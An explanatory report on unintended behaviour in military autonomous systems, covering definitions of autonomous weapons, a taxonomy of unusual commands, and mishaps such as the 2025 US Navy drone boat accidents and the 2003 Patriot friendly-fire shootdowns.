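# Unintended behaviour in military autonomous systems: past mishaps and how to anticipate failures from unusual commands

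## What are unintended behaviour and unusual commands?

Military autonomous systems are drones, boats, ground vehicles and weapons whose software carries out part of a task without a person steering it. That part may be as small as holding a course when the radio link drops, or it may extend to finding and attacking a target. Some of the software consists of explicit rules written by programmers. A growing share consists of learned components, which get their behaviour from data or from trial and error during training. The Pentagon has more than 300 artificial intelligence (AI) projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten such projects, whose uses include identifying targets and processing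 surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

Unintended behaviour is anything a military autonomous system does that neither its designers nor its operators wanted. It can occur even when every part works, as when an operator mistypes a waypoint and a boat follows it onto a reef. It may lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury or damage, or it may only leave a boat drifting and waste a few hours. It doesn't have to involve a weapon firing. In the US Navy's drone boat tests of 2025, the problem was how the boats moved.

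### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Definitions usually start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version used "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, dropping "human" made little difference because the department defined an operator as a person. A larger change may be coming, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

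The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC (2026) uses wording even closer to the American definition in a position paper published in March. The paper explains that after someone activates the weapon, sensors and software trigger a strike when something in the surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised description of what to attack. The user therefore does not know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, when, or where.

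Neither definition mentions AI. An ICRC paper reposted by Derechos says that existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple, rule-based software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. An autonomous weapon can therefore go wrong without having any learned components. Learned components can also cause problems in unarmed vehicles, but the directive gives no guidance on these cases because the department excluded unarmed platforms from it.

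A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may track the target, control when it fires and steer itself in the last seconds. A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or flotilla, not every tank of a given model.

The department classifies a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what people intend it to do, and a single machine can meet both descriptions. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to run a whole mission while an operator watches and can step in. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each engagement, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Where only a setting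 or a procedural rule separates the two categories, a wrong command might be enough to move a weapon from one to the other.

Other bodies define autonomous weapons differently. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, refers to weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, which, read literally, includes a system that only identifies them. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the UN's convention on conventional weapons agreed a non-binding text. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), its description covers one or more weapons that together locate, select and strike a target without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability and reliability, the two properties most relevant to unintended behaviour.

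The Department of Defense uses a separate term, "unintended engagement", for the outcome that worries it most, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on intent, a commander's deliberate attack on a building in the mistaken belief that it holds weapons seems to fall outside it, at least with respect to the building itself. The department's stated goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while still meeting mission objectives. The glossary does not give a figure for what is acceptable.

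### From order to action

Suppose an officer wants an armed drone to search a valley for rocket launchers. She marks the area on a screen and picks a target type. Her ground station encodes these choices in a message and sends it to the drone by radio. The drone's software decodes the message and switches the drone into search mode. Other software plans a route, operates the engine and control surfaces, and compares the camera images with the target type. When it finds a match, the drone reports it and waits, or attacks if the officer has authorised this in advance.

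The best public evidence of learned components in this chain concerns recognition. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* draws on a New York Times investigation of Russian drones that flew into Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Investigators found a consumer minicomputer in two of them, along with terrain images for navigation and code that specified what the makers had trained the drone to attack. Operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station without designating a target. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck an apartment building. In the more common arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator designates the target and the software only keeps the drone locked onto it for the final seconds. The recognition software may be much the same in both cases, but with last-mile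 autonomy a person still chooses the target.

Less is documented about the software further up the chain. In October 2026, by the US Air Force's account, an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet in flight, and the jet's own software carried them out. That software had to turn the directives into headings and speeds, but how much of it was learned is not public. Engineers can train components for planning and steering, often by trial and error in a simulator. They can also use a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, to interpret a written or spoken order. Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A has switched in mid-flight between autonomy programs from two companies, so the same order could in principle get a different interpretation a minute later.

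Ordinary code normally still surrounds all this. It decodes messages, tracks the current mode, enforces limits on speed or area, and runs most of the safeguards. An interlock is a physical or software lock that blocks an action, such as arming a warhead, until stated conditions are met. A runtime monitor is a simple program, which engineers check separately, that watches the running system and overrides it when it is about to break a limit.

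Designers can list much of what ordinary code will do. The Department of Defense uses "operating state" for a variable that reflects a system's status, and "state transition matrix" for the table that shows how the system can move from one state to another. A command is then often a request to change state. A drone with 10 states and 30 possible commands has 10 × 30 = 300 combinations of state and command, and a normal mission may use a few dozen of them. Two commands in a row give 10 × 30 × 30 = 9,000 combinations. A team can check these by machine, or decide which ones deserve attention through hazard analysis, a structured search before use for ways a system could cause harm. The team can't make such a table for a learned component that takes in camera pictures, because nobody can list every possible picture.

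A trained component is also vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers trained it on and the data it receives in use. This happens, for example, when a recogniser trained on summer photographs flies over snow. The directive's glossary has no entry for the term, but before a system is fielded, the department requires a regime for monitoring changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use".

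### Five kinds of unusual command

In this report, a command is any message that sets what a system does, such as a mode, a destination, a target type, an area, a limit or a stop. A person or another machine may send it, and machine senders will probably become more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon, in US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon says its AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

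Unusual commands are those that the designers did not foresee, or that the testers did not try in the circumstances in which the system receives them. The division below is provisional and unofficial, and the examples are invented.

| Kind of command | Military example |
|---|---|
| Valid, but sent at the wrong moment | "Take off" reaches a drone while the ground crew is still loading it. |
| Outside the tested range | A planner sets a search area of 400 square kilometres for a drone that testers never sent beyond 50. |
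| Ambiguous or conflicting | One headquarters orders a drone to hold over a bridge, and another orders it to clear the same airspace. |
| Missing, late or corrupted | Jamming blocks the "abort" that an operator sends ten seconds before impact. |
| Hostile | The enemy records a genuine "change area" message and transmits it again an hour later. |

Whether a command is unusual depends on the state of the system and on its operating conditions, meaning the environments, tasks and commands for which engineers designed and tested it. Most unusual commands would look ordinary on the operator's screen. Telling a boat to stop is harmless when it is alone at sea but may cause a collision in a shipping lane, and a quadcopter that responds to the same command by cutting its motors will fall. Familiar conditions can also be untested in combination. A drone may have passed its tests at full speed, at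 full load and at night, but never have flown with all three together.

The kinds of unusual command also overlap. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The order was clear and nobody made a mistake in sending it, but it is now out of date and therefore ambiguous. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or how it would identify them.

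A missing command is the easiest to overlook. Designers have to decide in advance what the system should do when no command arrives. They usually choose a safe state, a condition such as stopping or returning to base that the system falls back to when something is wrong, though the quadcopter shows that no single state is safe everywhere. Lost commands are also common in war. Hindustan Times reports that jamming along the front in Ukraine is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Builders have responded with drones that need no radio link. The ones that flew into Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for reaching an operator, so nobody could have sent them a correction or a stop command after launch.

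### Three kinds of cause

An unusual command leads to a failure only when part of the system, or someone around it, responds badly. Accounts of mishaps often fail to distinguish three causes that need different fixes. Suppose the officer's drone attacks a farmer's lorry instead of a rocket launcher.

A component may have broken. For example, the camera may have frozen while the software kept steering by an old image. This category also includes coding errors that make the program depart from its specification. The fix is to replace the part or correct the code.

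Alternatively, every component may have worked as designed, but in a situation nobody foresaw. The camera was sound and the recogniser performed as well as it had in testing, but the lorry carried a folded crane that resembled a launch tube. Replacing parts would not help. The designers need different requirements or training data, or the commanders need tighter limits on where the drone may go.

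Unintended behaviour can also occur because a person misunderstood what the system would do. For example, an officer might believe that search mode only reports what it finds, as it did in last year's software, when the new version also attacks. The remedy is to change the screen, the training and the procedures.

The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" for problems with many different causes. Its glossary lists malfunctions, software coding errors, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", human error, faulty human-machine interaction, and enemy action such as jamming and decoys. That breadth suits a policy meant to reduce unintended engagements from any source, but it is less useful to an investigator, who needs to know whether the problem was an electrical fault, the system's data or the operator's training. The causes also combine. For example, an enemy decoy may exploit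 a gap in the training data while an operator trusts the result too much.

Outsiders seldom get the evidence needed to tell a drone that chooses its own target from one that follows an operator's choice. Both can have the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times notes. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could establish what the software was for because its makers had left the module unencrypted.

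## What went wrong in the US Navy's drone boat tests of 2025?

Between May and July 2025, the US Navy had three mishaps while testing uncrewed boats off California and elsewhere. In May a group of the boats stopped and drifted. In June one capsized the boat towing it, and in July one ran over another. The June accident is the best documented and the clearest case of an unusual command.

The boats tested in June and July came out of a hurried effort to buy drones. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them. By June 2025 its deadline was less than two months away.

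### The accident at Channel Islands Harbor

The journalist Katrina Manson gives the fullest account of the June accident in *Project Maven*, her 2026 book on the Pentagon's use of AI. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the passage. The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot uncrewed speedboats built by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris Technologies and Anduril had each written software to drive them, and the Navy was testing that software more than the boats.

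On the afternoon of 23 June, support vessels began towing the GARCs out of the marina. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, with a safety lock preventing the software from switching it on. The plan was to enable autonomy mode only when the boats were well out to sea.

An operator on the dock then accidentally sent a message to a GARC that ran L3Harris's software. The message released the lock, and autonomy mode came on while the GARC was still on its tow line. In that mode the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from all other objects. The GARC lurched forward and sped off, slowed down and sped up again, and then swung back and forth in half circles in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain could not take control of it. The drone's movements capsized his boat and threw him into the water. The drone then turned round and came back towards the towboat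 at speed.

Another captain, who was towing a different GARC, steered his towboat between the drone and the man in the water. A third towboat pulled the man out. The whole incident took about three minutes.

The first press report was DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. In it, the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said that emergency responders recovered the captain and that he declined medical attention. The towboat may have reached him before the responders took over. The organisation said its preliminary investigation had found "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether that command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

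A safety investigation later traced the command to the operator on the dock, who had made what Manson calls a "fat-finger mistake". L3Harris told her that the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control a mix of platforms from different manufacturers. The Navy had already stopped the exercise for a safety stand-down and begun adding safety procedures. The drone boats then got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons.

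### A distance rule on a tethered boat

Most of the parts in this accident seem to have worked as designed. The radio link delivered the message, the lock opened on command, the software tried to keep its distance, and the tow line held. But the distance rule was meant for open water, and here it was running on a boat tied to another boat.

A towed boat can't get further from the towboat than the line allows. If the line was 20 metres long, for example, the GARC would have stayed roughly 60 metres too close whatever its software did. The published accounts don't give the line's length, so we can only infer that the rule was impossible to satisfy, but the inference seems fairly safe because a line of more than 80 metres would be awkward inside a marina. Even if someone had cut the line, the GARC would probably still have been too close to something, because the Navy's statement places the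 accident within the marina, where there were other towboats and presumably docks and moored boats.

The inference also fits the way the boat moved. A boat pulling outwards on a taut line can only travel in an arc around whatever holds the other end, which would look much like the half circles Manson describes. A sideways pull on a tow line can also capsize the towing vessel, a well-known hazard called girting. The distance rule does not explain why the drone turned back towards the towboat, and Manson says the reasons remain unclear. Two guesses are that the line swung it round or that the software was steering away from something on the far side.

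The same message would have been the normal way to start the test a few miles out to sea. The command was valid but came at the wrong moment, and trials of a free boat in open water would not have revealed the danger. To find it, someone had to ask what would happen if a boat entered autonomy mode while under tow, which is the kind of question hazard analysis is meant to raise.

The physical button presumably means that a radio message alone can no longer start the boat. It doesn't let a towboat captain stop a drone that is already moving, and Manson mentions no change to the distance rule. She also argues that the programme had problems that more buttons could not solve. At the time, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. By the August deadline, the programme had delivered hundreds of drones, far short of its initial goal.

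### Operator error or software failure?

In August 2025 a person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both the June accident and the July collision stemmed from software failures combined with human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Manson's passage describes the operator's mistake but no software failure.

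If the only thing that went wrong was a mistake on the dock, a button that blocks such mistakes is a reasonable fix. But if the software also failed, the same thing could happen again without anybody touching the wrong control.

Manson's account of what triggered the accident deserves more weight than Reuters'. It is later, reports what the investigation found, and is specific about the message and the lock. Reuters' explanation comes from one anonymous person who explained two accidents together, so the communication breakdowns may apply mainly to the July collision.

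But Manson's account leaves room for a software failure. The message released a lock meant to prevent the switch to autonomy mode. Releasing the lock is not the same as switching the mode, and she says only that the mode "had somehow turned on". The software may have been designed to start as soon as nothing prevented it. An earlier request to start may have been held until the lock was released, or the one message may have both released the lock and switched the mode. The Navy's account doesn't resolve this. The Navy says the command turned the engine on, while Manson says the engine was in neutral, which usually means that it is already running. Because BlackSea's boat took orders from L3Harris's software, the two companies' programs could plausibly have held different records of which mode the boat was in. That would count as a communication breakdown in Reuters' sense, but confirming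 it would require the message logs.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Reuters reported the pause, citing two people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the pause. L3Harris declined to comment on it, but Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy products, said that it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its software. The pause suggests that officials had concerns, but it is weak evidence about what caused either accident.

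### The July collision

The July test was supposed to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One of them stalled, and officials were still trying to fix a software glitch when a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the boats' appearance that the stalled one was probably a Saronic Corsair and the other a GARC. In the clip, the GARC rides up on a wave just before the impact, passes over the Corsair's foredeck and seems to continue on its course.

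The only public explanation for the July collision is a vague one, that a software glitch stopped the Corsair. The GARC's failure to avoid it is more worrying and has not been publicly explained. The GARC in the June accident had a rule to stay 80 metres from everything, and a working rule like that should have kept the July boat clear too. But it isn't clear from the two press accounts what software the July boat was running, or whether it was driving itself or under remote control, which a GARC also allows. The cause could have been a faulty sensor, software that wasn't designed to watch for drifting boats, or an operator who assumed the boat would avoid obstacles by itself.

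The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the systems could and couldn't do. Four people told Reuters that the Navy's procurement unit for drone boats was under review because of a series of setbacks, and that the Navy might restructure it or shut it down.

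### The May exercise

The May incident, which involved Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, became public six months later in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats "rejected their inputs" and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked through the night to tow them in and finished at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's summary, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, puts the number that idled at over a dozen.

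According to both summaries, the boats stopped because they did not accept or follow their instructions, but neither summary explains why. The word "inputs" could mean commands from the operators or data passing between Lattice and the boats' own controls. The sailors who wrote about the incident wanted someone to correct the "software configuration", which suggests a problem with settings. *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, by Martin Chomsky in Defence Industry Europe, summarises an essay in which Anduril replied. The company said that several uncrewed boats needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It offered this as an example of what happens when large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions. A mismatch of settings or message formats would fit both the sailors' request and Anduril's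 explanation. One program could have rejected messages from another and fallen back to idle.

If that is right, the software rejected messages in May that the operators needed it to accept, whereas in June it accepted a message that it should have rejected at that moment. Stricter checks on incoming commands might have prevented the June accident, but they could also make a failure like the one in May more likely.

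In a routine follow-up report, four sailors described "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the contractor. By "misguidances" they apparently meant that company representatives had misled the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the configuration. Law in Action notes that such language is unusual for this kind of report. The Navy said that the exercise was handled safely, which is compatible with the sailors' warning about what could happen if the software stayed as it was.

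The Navy has continued to use the boats and now arms them. SOF News' *Navy Deploys GARC Sea Drone for Autonomous ISR Operations* relays a report that GARCs went to the Middle East in early 2026. Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026) reports that GARCs running Lattice struck a decommissioned warship at that year's Rim of the Pacific exercise. In July 2026, three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes US Central Command as calling this the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. The Corsair can carry up to 1,000 pounds, so a boat that stalls or receives an accidental command could now be carrying a large amount of explosive.

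### Anduril's other test failures

The drone boats were among several uncrewed systems that had problems. Chomsky describes an Altius drone that fell 2.4 kilometres over Eglin, an Air Force base in Florida, and another that spiralled and crashed. A Ghost X, an uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control near Hohenfels in Germany in January 2025. The Daily Upside reports that in August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. These look like ordinary development failures, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that an unusual command caused any of them.

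Anduril answered in an essay that it does fail, "a lot", and that this is how it develops products. The company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and it accused reporters of picking out a few anomalies. Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. She gave no results for those hours, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate.

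Anduril's defence has considerable merit. Tests exist to find faults, and a developer that never crashes anything is probably not testing very hard. The columnist in Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* thinks that if failed tests are the worst complaint against Anduril, it is doing very well. But the defence depends on the company learning from each failure. A former worker told WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* that Altius tests sometimes went ahead before anyone had processed the data from the previous one. Anduril said that WIRED's questions contained inaccurate or misleading claims, but declined to address them one by one.

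The defence is also weaker for the May exercise than for a drone falling onto a test range, because other vessels were sharing the water with the boats. Anduril argues in its essay that an "85 percent solution" in service today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That is reasonable if the missing 15 per cent is range or speed, but harder to accept if it is the boats' ability to respond correctly to commands.

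### Was a learned component to blame?

None of these accounts attributes the May, June or July incidents to a learned component. Where they give details, they describe things that programmers normally write as explicit rules, such as a lock, a mode, a fixed distance of 80 metres and a configuration.

Public databases can give the impression that AI caused the accidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) lists the June accident, although its description mentions only software failures, human error and communication breakdowns. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attributes the June and July accidents to "AI-related malfunctions" in its entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing*. A machine wrote that text, which uses the label on the grounds that boats that navigate by themselves are AI systems,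 not because of any finding about the cause.

The monitor's labels aren't consistent either. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* labels one outlet's copy of a Reuters story about the Altius crashes an "AI Hazard", meaning that harm is only possible, and another outlet's copy an "AI Incident", meaning that harm has occurred. Counts of learned software failures based on such lists will be too high.

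The boats' software may have included learned components, although none have been publicly reported. In their public replies, L3Harris and Anduril did not say which parts of their software were trained. A learned component could most plausibly have played a part in the July collision, because engineers often use them to recognise obstacles in camera images, and the GARC did not avoid a boat directly in its path. But it is not public whether the GARC was using a camera to look for obstacles.

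## What other mishaps have caused concern?

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons involve air defences. These systems follow aircraft and missiles on radar, classify them by rules that programmers wrote, and can fire within seconds. The systems in the accidents below had no learned components, but their failures still matter for newer weapons because the ordinary code around a learned component can fail in the same ways.

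### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where little else flies. The Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, and the early guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle every step.

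On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

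A person approved that shot. The battery was in a semi-automatic mode, according to Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But the approval added little protection, since nearly all the crew's information came from the machine.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. Programmers had based the classification rules on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, so the rules were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through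 a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry used one item on the list, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, but the phrase is easy to misread. FlightGlobal wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode" and that this led the system to misclassify the aircraft, which sounds as though the machine had been making the decision. A 2003 Army briefing is similarly ambiguous. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) presents the briefing's warning to "avoid autonomous fire units" as advice against automatic operation, although it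 may have been about isolated batteries.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not launch missiles.

On 2 April a Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the system fires once it has a hostile track and a ready launcher, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile,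 and the pilot died.

This is probably the clearest wartime example of an ordinary command having an unexpected effect. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have done what the director expected. The standby arrangement, which was less than two weeks old, changed the effect of that familiar order. The commanders had in effect improvised an interlock that the order to get ready would also release. Similarly, in the drone boat accident of June 2025, one message released a lock that was the main restraint on the software.

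Sources disagree about how the Patriot came to hit the F/A-18. Hawley states as fact that the seeker wandered onto the aircraft, while Scharre treats this as a possibility and says that Army investigators never settled the matter. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Patriot had classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. If the board was right, the fault lay more in classification than in the radar's false track. The order to bring the launchers to ready would have had the same effect either way.

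An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He had written a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode. Years later, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

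The Defense Science Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar had locked onto his aircraft. The strike destroyed the radar but killed nobody. The board criticised the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in many training exercises before the war without anyone fixing it. It also found that air-defence systems did not share enough information and that the Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack. The crews instead faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

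Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were mistaken shootdowns, a rate of 18 per cent that Army investigators called unacceptable. The board pointed out that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the failure rate per observation tiny. Both figures are correct, but the rate per observation matters to a pilot flying past a Patriot, while a commander deciding whether to trust the system when it identifies a target needs the rate per engagement.

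The board recommended more operator control. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the restriction more or less took the Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

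### The Vincennes, the McCain and a gun in South Africa

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the Airbus correctly, and its recordings showed the aircraft climbing. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, and he gave the order to fire.

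The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and mainly blamed the crew's errors under stress. But the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crew members had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reassigned the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. One later, unproven explanation is that the captain asked about the old number and got a true answer about the wrong aircraft. If so, his query was valid, but its meaning had changed while the crew were busy.

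In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the *Vincennes* with the 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed that crew too, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. A sailor trying to transfer only the throttle controls to another console had accidentally transferred the steering, and the crew believed the ship had lost its steering. The software met its written requirements, but Ding argues that software also fails when its users cannot operate it safely, and the *McCain* collision is good evidence for his view.

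In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 others at an army training ground at Lohatlha. The army initially said the gun had jammed and then fired uncontrollably. Because a computer could aim the gun, press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, and the accident is now often cited as a case of a robot weapon going berserk. A military board of inquiry instead blamed a small broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. The cause remains disputed. If the board was right, the accident is relevant to maintenance and to where soldiers should stand during live firing, but has almost no bearing on autonomy.

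### Are such accidents unavoidable?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. He meant systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully list in advance, and which are tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. The two properties require conflicting kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps spread fast, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment.

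Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

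Scharre applies the argument to weapons, using the Patriot as his military case. Part of the argument rests on probability. If each encounter between a weapon and a friendly aircraft has a chance *p* of ending in a mistaken shot, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 10 per cent over 100,000 encounters and about 86 per cent over two million. These figures are invented, but the Defense Science Board did describe encounters in the millions. Under Perrow's theory, designers also cannot work out *p* beforehand, because the dangerous combinations are the ones they did not think of.

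In war, an enemy is also looking for those combinations, and autonomy can increase the damage from any one of them. Scharre illustrates this by imagining the same faulty target-recognition software in several weapons that attack radars. A HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a particular radar, searches a small area for a short time, and the pilot can decline to fire another. An Israeli Harpy can search for over two and a half hours but has only one warhead. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all. A whole fleet with the same software might do this at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

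Scharre wants to keep people in the loop so that they can interrupt such a series, like a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. The Patriot shootdowns only partly support his argument. People could stop the batteries after each shootdown, which probably prevented more, but the operators did not prevent the first wrong shot in either case.

A rival school of researchers studies organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as the US Navy's submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to Ding, who reviews both schools, these researchers credit the safety record to habits such as deferring to whoever knows the equipment best and learning from small failures. The organisations also escape Perrow's dilemma over control by centralising authority in normal times and shifting it to experienced people on the spot when something goes wrong, even if they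 have to bypass a procedure. Some scholars have proposed this as a model for handling autonomous weapons.

The reply is persuasive against a strong reading of Perrow. Even if accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time", armed forces care a great deal whether they happen once a year or once a century. It is less clear that the Navy's habits would transfer to autonomous weapons. Nuclear submariners train for a long time on equipment that changes slowly. Hawley says the Army reduced both the training and the experience level of its Patriot crews after the 1991 war. Software updates can also change an autonomous weapon's behaviour overnight, and if the system has no crew on board, no experienced sailor is there to help.

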